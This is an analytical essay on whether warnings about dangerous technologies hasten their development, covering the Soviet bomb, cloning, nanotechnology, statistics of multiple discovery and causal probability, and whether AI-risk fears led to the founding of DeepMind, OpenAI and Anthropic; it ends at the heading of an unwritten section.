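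Groves was mainly wrong about the Soviet economy. He thought that a country ruined by war could not build an atomic industry quickly, and Gordin says he failed to allow for Stalin's ability to force it to do so. His estimate of how long the Soviets would need also changed, from seven to ten years in September 1945 to five to 20 in October and 15 to 20 in November.

Bethe and Seitz's date is close to Holloway's estimate for a Soviet bomb without espionage, but the match is weak evidence for his estimate. Many people said "five years", and some went on saying it as the years passed. They also meant different things by having a bomb, such as a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Kurchatov had the stolen secrets and knew the Soviet programme from the inside, yet his target of 1947 was wrong by two years, which is about as large as the effect of espionage that people are trying to measure.

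### From fear of Germany to the Soviet bomb

Soviet spies could steal the American design only because the Americans had produced one. If warnings about Germany hastened the Manhattan Project, they brought forward the theft of the design as well as Stalin's crash programme. The time gained depends on when the American bomb would have come without the warnings, and on how long the Soviet Union would then have taken to follow:

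Soviet test = date of American bomb + gap between the two

time gained from the warnings = delay to the American bomb without them + change in the gap

The actual gap between the American and Soviet bombs was four years. Without the warnings, the Americans might have had a bomb in August 1946, a year late, because the war was still a reason to build one. Or the project might have slipped into peacetime and produced a bomb in August 1950. The table gives the date of the Soviet test in each case and the time the warnings gained.

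| Gap | American bomb in August 1946 | American bomb in August 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | August 1949 (none) | August 1953 (four years) |
| Four years | August 1950 (one year) | August 1954 (five years) |
| Six years | August 1952 (three years) | August 1956 (seven years) |

A three-year gap allows for Soviet catch-up, since industry would have had longer to recover from the war and Kurchatov's laboratory longer to prepare. A six-year gap assumes that the spies would have had much less to steal, so it adds two years, the top of the usual estimate of how much time espionage saved.

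If the American bomb had come only a year later, a gap of about four years between it and the Soviet bomb seems most likely. Fuchs would probably still have gone to Los Alamos, and the Soviet search for uranium, which became urgent only after Hiroshima, would also have started later. The warnings would then have sped up the Soviet bomb by about a year.

The five-year delay is harder to judge. Fuchs had joined the American project as part of a wartime British mission, and a peacetime project might have been harder to spy on. But Soviet physicists would have had more time to progress without an American bomb to copy. If their small programme would have produced a bomb by 1954 anyway, the warnings could not have saved more than about five years, however long the gap.

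These figures are for a case with no warnings at all about a German bomb. Einstein's letter probably made little difference to the American date, so removing it alone would have changed the Soviet date very little. If the war alone would have led the United States to build a bomb by August 1945, the warnings gained the Soviet Union no time by this route.

The time saved by espionage can't be added to these figures. The spies had already shortened the real four-year gap, and without an American project they would have had no American secrets to steal. If the warnings brought the Soviet bomb forward by five years and the spies by two, the total is not seven, because the spies' two years depended on the project that the warnings had sped up.

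## How often do technologies arrive without warnings, and warnings without technologies?

In the cases so far, somebody warned about a technology and somebody later started a programme to build it. Studying only such cases makes warnings look more powerful than they are, because it leaves out the forgotten warnings about technologies that nobody built.

Suppose people warn about 100 technologies, and 10 of these get a programme. Another 900 attract no warning, and 90 of them get a programme. The rate is 10 per cent either way, so there is no sign that warnings make a difference. Yet a book on the 10 technologies that had both would describe 10 warnings, each followed by a programme. Studying all 100 programmes would be better, but it would show only that a tenth of them followed a warning. That could mean that warnings help, hinder or do nothing, depending on how many technologies people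 warned about in total.

A fair test needs all four combinations. In the table, a programme is an organised and funded effort to build the technology in question.

| | Programme | No programme |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | American atomic bomb, al-Qaeda's weapons effort | Cobalt bomb, self-replicating machines, human reproductive cloning |
| Little or no warning | Jet engine, Bell Labs' transistor | The transistor that Julius Lilienfeld described in 1926 |

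### Warnings that led to nothing

In February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard said on the radio that such a bomb could be designed to spread enough radioactivity to kill everyone on Earth. The weapon became known as the cobalt bomb. Szilard was warning listeners where the arms race could lead, not proposing that anyone build it.

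There is no public evidence that any country built a cobalt bomb. Britain put a little cobalt in a nuclear test in Australia in 1957, but only to measure the explosion. The idea was famous enough to appear in the novel *On the Beach* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*, so obscurity doesn't explain the lack of a programme. A more likely explanation is that a weapon that also kills its owner has little military use. Fear of a rival can lead a government to copy a weapon only if it would want to have that weapon.

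The engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He warned that if the copying got out of control, the machines could destroy life on Earth. He also promised enormous benefits, so the book promoted the technology as well as warning about it.

Nobody is known to have run a serious programme to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997, did aim to build an atom-by-atom assembler, but went on to sell instruments and materials. In 2000 the American government announced a large nanotechnology initiative, which mostly paid for research on materials, electronics and chemistry. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who supported the initiative, argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible.

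This case's place in the table therefore depends on how one defines the technology. If it is self-replicating machines, the warning came but the technology did not follow. If it is nanotechnology in general, the warning came before a very large programme, and a critic could list Drexler's book next to Einstein's letter. Unless people define the technology before they search for cases, they will choose whichever definition suits their argument.

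Human cloning is different because the warnings led to bans. The biologist James Watson warned about it in 1971. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning the following month, and Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001.

A few people on the fringes of medicine said they had tried to clone humans anyway. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence. The fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had transferred cloned embryos to women, but he reported no births. The underlying science kept advancing as mainstream researchers cloned other animals and, in 2013, made stem cells from cloned human embryos.

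The warnings probably delayed human cloning, which would make their A negative. But the low success rate was also an obstacle. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, which would have put off most doctors and parents even if human cloning had been legal.

These three cases cannot show how often warnings fail to start a programme, because they were chosen as examples of that failure. Nobody has a complete list of warnings from which to calculate a rate.

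### Programmes that began without one

The British air force officer Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and private investors eventually paid for his company. In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain won the support of Ernst Heinkel, an aircraft manufacturer who wanted faster planes. Both inventors were offering speed, and neither needed a warning about the other to start. Once the war began, their governments had a rival to fear, so warnings may have played a part in keeping the programmes going.

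Scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a working transistor by the end of 1947. The company wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes, which were bulky and unreliable. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that when Bell Labs went to patent the transistor, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built his device, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time.

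The transistor therefore appears in the table twice, once as an idea that nobody pursued and once as a successful programme. Every case needs a time limit for the same reason. A warning may lead to nothing within five years but to a programme within thirty.

### The probability of necessity

If we had a full count for each part of the table, we could estimate how often a warning was needed. Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both did happen. For warnings, the usual estimate is:

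PN = 1 − P(programme without warning) ÷ P(programme with warning)

Suppose that 30 per cent of technologies with a warning get a programme within ten years, compared with 15 per cent of those without. The probability of necessity (PN) is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. If the formula applies, half of the programmes that followed a warning would not have started within the ten years without the warning.

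Courts use similar reasoning. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) describes a lawsuit over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California wanted proof that the implants had at least doubled the risk of illness. A doubled risk makes the probability of necessity (PN) at least 50 per cent, which is often taken to mean that the implants more likely than not caused the illness.

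Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the formula is exact if nothing else makes both the warning and the programme more likely, and if a warning never prevents a programme that would otherwise have started.

The first assumption is very doubtful for warnings. A technology that looks likely to work attracts both people who want to build it and people who fear it. The table divides 500 imaginary technologies into promising and unpromising ones.

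| Technologies | Warned about | Of which got a programme | Not warned about | Of which got a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Unpromising | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 400 | 60 |

Half of the promising technologies and a tenth of the unpromising ones get a programme whether or not anyone warns about them, so warnings have no effect. But the bottom row shows the same 30 and 15 per cent as before, so the formula still gives a PN of 0.5. That attributes 15 programmes to the warnings when they would have started anyway. Technologies with warnings get programmes more often because half of them are promising, compared with an eighth of the others.

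Tian and Pearl give a correction for this problem, which still relies on the second assumption:

PN = simple estimate + [P(programme without warning) − P(programme if nobody had warned about anything)] ÷ P(warning and programme)

In the example, 90 of the 500 technologies (18 per cent) would have got a programme if nobody had warned about anything. Thirty of the 500 (6 per cent) had both a warning and a programme. The correction is (0.15 − 0.18) ÷ 0.06 = −0.5, which lowers PN to zero, the correct value.

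The 18 per cent is hard to estimate in real history because we would need to know how promising each technology looked before anyone warned about it. Hindsight distorts that judgement. The atomic bomb, for example, looks far more promising today than it did to most physicists in 1939.

Human cloning casts doubt on the second assumption, because a warning may have stopped a cloning programme. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how far wrong the formula can go when some effects are negative. A version about warnings could have equal numbers of weapons and medical techniques, with warnings assigned at random. Warnings would raise the share of weapons that get a programme from 10 to 40 per cent, and lower the share of medical techniques that get one from 80 to 10 per cent.

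Overall, 25 per cent of technologies with a warning get a programme, against 45 per cent of those without. The formula gives 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.25 = −0.8, which is impossible for a probability. For every 100 weapons and 100 medical techniques with warnings, there are 50 programmes, 40 of them for weapons. At most 10 of those 40 would have started anyway, so at least 30 of the 50 programmes depended on a warning and PN is at least 0.6. Warnings can therefore prevent more programmes than they start even when most of the programmes that follow a warning would not have started without it.

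### Would somebody else have done it?

Even a warning that was necessary for a programme might have been replaceable, if somebody else would soon have given a similar one. Researchers have rarely studied how replaceable warnings are, but they have often studied the same question about discoveries. If several people independently make a discovery, the absence of any one of them should not delay it much.

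In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, published a larger collection in 1961. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives its size as 264 cases, while Potter gives 261. Merton concluded that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. He called this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). It is hard to refute because one can always say that a lone discoverer got there before the others.

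Lists of duplicate discoveries have the same fault as a collection of famous warnings. They show that duplication happens but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. They also leave out failed attempts. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged that we usually don't know how many other scientists worked on a problem without solving it. If fifty tried and two succeeded, the discovery was much less certain than the two successes suggest.

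In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collects studies that start from a whole population of research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would end that way. A second study used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists confidentially deposit protein structures before they publish, so the researchers could detect two teams working on closely related proteins even if neither knew about the other. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. From these and similar results, Clancy estimates that about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous.

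Clancy's figure for inventions is less direct. The patent office later used about 14 per cent of 1.4 million American patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many applicants get round such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of the rejections are fatal, and 14 per cent × 57 per cent gives 8 per cent of inventions reinvented over a decade. He doesn't put much weight on this number. It would be too high if some later applicants copied the first patent, and too low if others found the patent in a search and gave up.

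Potter's figures are far higher. He took about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. He found more than one effort to make 105 of them (55 per cent), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). Alexander Graham Bell, for example, beat Elisha Gray in the race to patent the telephone by a few hours.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Most scientific papers and patents are minor, and few people look for the same minor result, but important problems attract more people. In the protein data, more teams worked on structures that biologists could expect to be widely cited. Potter also defines a duplicate more loosely. A serious attempt or even a plausible description can count, and he admits that he could not always tell whether two inventors were independent. The timescales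 differ too. A patent office may compare applications made within a few years of each other, while Lilienfeld's patent came more than twenty years before Bell Labs' transistor.

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's idea on a much larger scale. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 that had been cited at least 100 times and scored highly on a disruption index. A paper scores highly if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it was based on, as if it had replaced that work. They then looked for papers that had displaced the same earlier paper and treated these as multiple discoveries. A few earlier papers had far more such successors than Merton's mathematical model predicted. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

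That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because two papers can replace the same older work without making the same discovery. As a check, the authors found that a disruptive paper and the work it displaced shared a field label 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But a label such as "molecular biology" covers many different discoveries. They also say, as an example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they finished their model.

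The index can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) says that if one of the two papers cites the other, later researchers who cite both will seem to be relying on older work. The study by Li and colleagues therefore supports the claim that breakthroughs cluster better than it supports the claim that any particular breakthrough would have happened without its discoverer.

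### Arriving eventually and arriving on time

Even when scientists truly make the same discovery independently, that does not prove the discovery was inevitable. The philosophers Luca Tambolo and Gustavo Cevolani argued this in 2021, pointing to the background knowledge that researchers in the same field share. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) gives a similar explanation. Two scientists who have read the same papers and are asking the same question may well reach the same answer even if they never meet. Their agreement shows that the answer was reachable from their shared starting point, but science might have had a different starting point.

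The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001) that the individual inventor can often be replaced, but the knowledge behind the invention cannot. He thinks steam power would have been developed without James Watt, but digital computers, antibiotics and nuclear reactors would probably never have existed without the Western study of nature.

Mokyr describes three points at which history could have gone differently. People might not have acquired the necessary knowledge, they might not have turned it into a technique, or they might not have chosen to use that technique. Warnings seldom supply the knowledge. The discovery of fission, for example, was already in print when Einstein signed his letter. But a warning can persuade people to turn existing knowledge into a working device sooner, or to leave that knowledge unused, as with cloning.

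The knowledge needed for a technology can exist long before anyone uses it. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, the historian Joan Bromberg noted that the science and technology needed for the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. During such a gap, one person who draws attention to an idea could cause it to be developed much sooner.

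Isolated groups of scientists also don't duplicate much of each other's work. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two sides' research topics steadily diverged. Near the end of the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

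Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that the timing, order and details of technologies are quite open to influence, but that the major kinds will probably appear eventually. This is an informed judgement, since nobody can rerun history to test it. If Clancy is right, claims that a warning hastened a technology are generally more plausible than claims that the technology would never have existed without it.

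A discovery that is almost certain to be made eventually can still be delayed a long time if one person drops out. If somebody else has a 10 per cent chance of making it each year, which is Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea, there is an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that it will be made within 20 years, but the average wait is still ten years. At 2 to 3 per cent a year, the average wait is 33 to 50 years, and probably nobody will make the discovery within 20.

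The same calculation works for a warning, if we can estimate how soon somebody else would have given it. In 1939 several physicists were worried about a German bomb. If there was a 20 per cent chance each month that one of them would reach Roosevelt, losing Einstein's letter would have delayed the warning by five months on average. The delay to the bomb could have been shorter, since the committee Roosevelt set up in response to the letter did little in its first year.

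## Did fear of AI create the leading AI companies?

Einstein's letter was probably replaceable, but DeepMind's first backers may not have been. In 2010 hardly any investor would fund an attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. DeepMind's founders found one through AI-risk discourse (writing, meetings and advocacy about how advanced AI could be catastrophic). Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of Google was one reason OpenAI was founded the following year. Some of OpenAI's researchers left to set up Anthropic in 2021.

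*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. Metz and colleagues see a paradox in the fact that many of the people who say they fear AI most are also the keenest to build it. This fear is well documented, but it created the companies only if the founders would not have started them without it.

### DeepMind

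Demis Hassabis had other reasons to build AGI. Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes him as a chess prodigy who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18 to pursue his scientific curiosity. According to tianpan.co's summary of the biography (2026), he wanted to solve "the screaming mystery" of why anything exists and how consciousness arises. As a doctoral student in neuroscience, he read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who has to save humanity, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. Curiosity and a sense of destiny might have led him to start an AI company even if nobody had thought AI was dangerous.

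His co-founder Shane Legg both wanted to build such machines and feared them. Legg had worked for an AI start-up around 2000 and had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to a colleague. In his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, he urged people to prepare for the dangers. He had therefore chosen his career years before DeepMind was founded, and the danger had not deterred him.

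Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's account. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time.

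The introduction was probably replaceable, because someone who had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel would have looked for another way to reach him, and Thiel was a well-known supporter of the Summit and of Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel's money was harder to replace, but he doesn't seem to have invested mainly out of fear. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor motivated by fear would have had more reason to stay involved as the technology began to work.

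Other early investors were more worried. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had taken up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays. About two years after DeepMind began, Elon Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he wanted to colonise Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk thought about it for almost a minute and soon invested $5 million as a way to monitor the company, according to *The control key* (2023), which comes from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Hassabis's warning clearly led to an investment in his own company, but it cannot explain why DeepMind existed, because the company was already about two years old.

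Whether DeepMind would have existed without AI-risk discourse depends on how much of that discourse we remove. Hassabis would probably have met Thiel even without Yudkowsky's introduction, but he might have found nobody to fund him in 2010 without the Summit, the institute and everyone who cared about superhuman AI. Many of those people were enthusiasts, though. Yudkowsky had set up his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligent machine, and concentrated on the dangers only later. If these people had been enthusiastic but not afraid, the Summit might still have taken place with Thiel's support.

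Hassabis could also have tried again later. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Large companies were soon bidding millions for the three. DeepMind had nothing to do with that result, so investors would have become interested in AI at about the same time even if DeepMind hadn't existed. Failing to raise money in 2010 might therefore have delayed the company by two or three years, unless Hassabis had given up or gone to work for Google in the meantime.

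The DeepMind founders' concern about safety seems to have been sincere. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy the company, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Turning down money is better evidence of a motive than a statement in an interview. But it shows only that they cared how people used AGI, not that this concern led them to start building it.

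### The emails that started OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a popular 2014 book about the dangers of AI, had an "outsized" effect on the discussion, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015 and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

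On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent a plan for a lab that would begin with seven to ten people and put safety first, and Musk answered "Agree on all". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

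Altman's argument resembles the one that persuaded James Conant in 1941. Both men believed that a dangerous technology was coming and that the wrong people might get it first. Fear of AI alone would not have led to a new lab. In his plan, Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but he suggested holding it back until the lab was under way. If he had thought that governments could stop AI, he might have sent the letter and never started the lab.

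### Musk's account in court

Musk gave a different explanation in 2026, when he testified in his 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the lab's non-profit mission. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", he said, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk said Page, a founder of Google, had called him this for caring more about humans than about AI.

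Musk had a lot to gain from this story. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and his case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as a charity to protect humanity. But he didn't invent the quarrel for the trial. Isaacson's biography described it in 2023, before the lawsuit, and Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests at the party where they say it happened.

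Accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened. Metz and colleagues put the party in July 2015, and Musk also placed the conversation in that year. By July Altman had already proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to the plan, so the insult cannot have given either of them the idea. Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013. That is early enough to have influenced Musk, but it was Altman who proposed the lab, two years later.

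The insult may still have made Musk more committed. He later called it "the last straw", and by November he was offering as much of his time as would be useful. If this was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, he emailed Altman, "then action should follow belief". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the email among the trial exhibits. The email is much better evidence than the testimony, because Musk wrote it privately more than eight years before he sued. He may have been trying to impress a partner, but he was also offering time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla.

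Much of Elon Musk's fear was about who would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. That December he worried that a non-profit lacked the urgency to catch up. Someone who feared only the technology would have been less keen to hurry. His urgency makes more sense as fear of a rival or an ordinary wish to beat one. Those two motives are hard to tell apart because he had also lost his stake in DeepMind when Google bought it.

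Musk also testified that he came up with the idea and the name and provided all the initial funding. The emails of May and June contradict his claim about the idea, at least as far as the written record goes. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's account that he gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. On those figures he gave less than a third of the total, though OpenAI was his opponent in court and the total covers a longer period than the "initial" funding he testified about.

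Musk's backing could still have been essential. Altman wanted to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The promise may have persuaded researchers that the lab would last. But Altman was already approaching Bill Gates and other rich donors, so a smaller lab could perhaps have started without Musk.

Altman's testimony deserves the same caution. He told the court that the founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. This claim was useful to him because Musk, a former backer, had tried to take control of the lab. But it fits a 2017 message in which Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he should not be able to become the dictator either.

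The verdict does not help to decide between these accounts, because neither the jury nor the judge had to decide why anyone had founded OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advice and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge had also told the parties to keep the dangers of AI out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she said, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

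### Ambition, status and money

Altman later described his pitch to researchers as "just come build AGI". In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he says it worked because the aim was so heretical that it attracted only talented, original thinkers. The pitch appealed to ambition, and it would have worked on people who had no fear of AI.

The founders also used the lab's ideals for recruitment. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the public announcement was to attract top talent. Sutskever thought the lab should share less of its science as AGI came closer, but should share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Their public statements about benefiting humanity are therefore weaker evidence of motive than their private emails.

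Status and control mattered too. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and one proposal gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They had worked closely with him for two years and still weren't sure what motivated him, so outsiders have good reason to be cautious about claiming to know.

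Profit is a less convincing motive for founding OpenAI in 2015. It was then a non-profit that paid less than its rivals, so nobody could have counted on a stake like Brockman's, which is now worth about $30 billion. Musk's later conduct raises doubts about his motives. He told the court that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, and then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But he founded xAI in 2023, eight years after OpenAI, and his motives may have changed by then.

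### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, took the post as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on AI companies like OpenAI. Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill everyone, so saying he did the most to accelerate it is an effective insult. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* mentions that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

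Altman had firsthand knowledge of only some of the claims in his post. He was not at Thiel's party in 2010, so he was repeating what others had told him about DeepMind, though Mallaby and the New York Times reporters support that claim. He does know what interested him in AGI and why he helped start OpenAI. His 2015 emails fit his account, since the first begins by asking whether anyone could stop AI, the kind of question Yudkowsky's circle discussed. But they fit Bostrom's influence equally well, and Altman had praised Bostrom's book three months earlier. That book drew on Yudkowsky's work, so Yudkowsky may have influenced Altman indirectly.

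The post is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas were on Altman's mind when he helped found OpenAI, but poor evidence that OpenAI would not have existed without them. Altman could call an influence "critical" without having considered what he would have done otherwise, and he had a reason to exaggerate. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is an opinion about the whole field, and he did not estimate how much later AGI would arrive without him.

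Getting people interested in AGI is also different from warning them about it. Yudkowsky argued that AGI was possible, that it would be enormously powerful, and that it would be dangerous. A reader could start a company because of the first two claims while ignoring the third.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was present when OpenAI began and later led its work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into reducing the risks of AI. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. Five people told them that he and other researchers had asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, the researchers left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls.

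Amodei has disputed part of this. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was false that the group left because of the Microsoft deal, and noted that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to approach commercialisation, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. He now runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to deny ever objecting to selling it, but anonymous sources inside a bitter split also have motives for what they say.

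Both accounts include a concern about risk and a quarrel with OpenAI's leaders, and Anthropic probably would not have begun as it did without the two together. The concern alone was not enough, because Amodei and his colleagues had worried about AI for years while working at OpenAI. Other worried researchers stayed, and the safety researcher Jan Leike joined OpenAI in the year Anthropic began. The quarrel alone might have made them leave, since people often quit after falling out with the boss, but they might then have gone to Google or founded a different sort of start-up.

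The quarrel over Altman cannot be fully separated from fear of AI, because part of it was about whether he could be trusted with a dangerous technology. Someone who thought AI was an ordinary product would have cared less about that.

Anthropic's early funding supports the same conclusion. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Most of the next $580 million, in 2022, came from businesses run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported effective altruism and was later convicted of fraud. Amazon and Google invested billions only later. Commercial investors might have funded Anthropic if these early backers hadn't. Cohere, a language-model company co-founded by a former Google researcher, raised $40 million from ordinary venture capitalists in September 2021. That was about a third of Anthropic's first round, but the people who had just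 built GPT-3 could probably have raised more.

### Who else would have hired them?

The fact that all these meetings took place doesn't prove that they created the companies. People who want to build AGI tend to go to the same conferences and dinners. Brockman recalled on his blog that each guest at the August 2015 dinner where OpenAI took shape had come with their own ideas, though Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. If the guests were already looking for something like OpenAI, a different dinner might also have led to it.

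The best evidence for the sceptic is the competition for researchers. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid in the 2012 auction for Hinton and his students. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google because he and his students wanted to work there. OpenAI hired one of the students, Sutskever, from Google three years later. Musk testified that Google's founders had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever.

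In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering the people OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire. OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 a year.

| Researcher | Other employer | Yearly pay, earned or offered |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000, with hopes of $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million, offered verbally |
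| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 plus $600,000 in shares |

Without OpenAI, most of these people would have gone on doing AI research at Google, DeepMind or Facebook. Goodfellow joined OpenAI but returned to Google about a year later. Anthropic's founders would also have had no trouble finding work. DeepMind's first recruits in 2010 had fewer alternatives in industry, because companies were not yet competing to hire AI researchers, so more of them might have stayed in universities.

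The same figures are also some evidence against the sceptic. Researchers who turned down hundreds of thousands of dollars a year must have wanted something that Google and Facebook did not offer. Altman told Musk on the day of the launch, when DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, that the team thought DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was reassuring a funder, and the researchers may have joined for the freedom or the chance to work with Sutskever. But the mission probably helped OpenAI hire people it could not otherwise have afforded, and a purely commercial start-up would have found it harder to hire them.

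The three companies' origins were linked. Musk feared DeepMind partly because Hassabis had told him what AI might do, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after Amodei had led its work on GPT-3. Without the fear of AI, DeepMind would probably still have been founded, though perhaps a few years later. OpenAI would probably not have begun in 2015 as a non-profit meant to rival Google, and without OpenAI there would probably have been no Anthropic. But Google, Microsoft and Baidu were already competing for AI researchers in 2012 and needed no warning to do so, so some large company would have been leading the field even without these three.

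## Would deep learning have scaled without people worried about AI?

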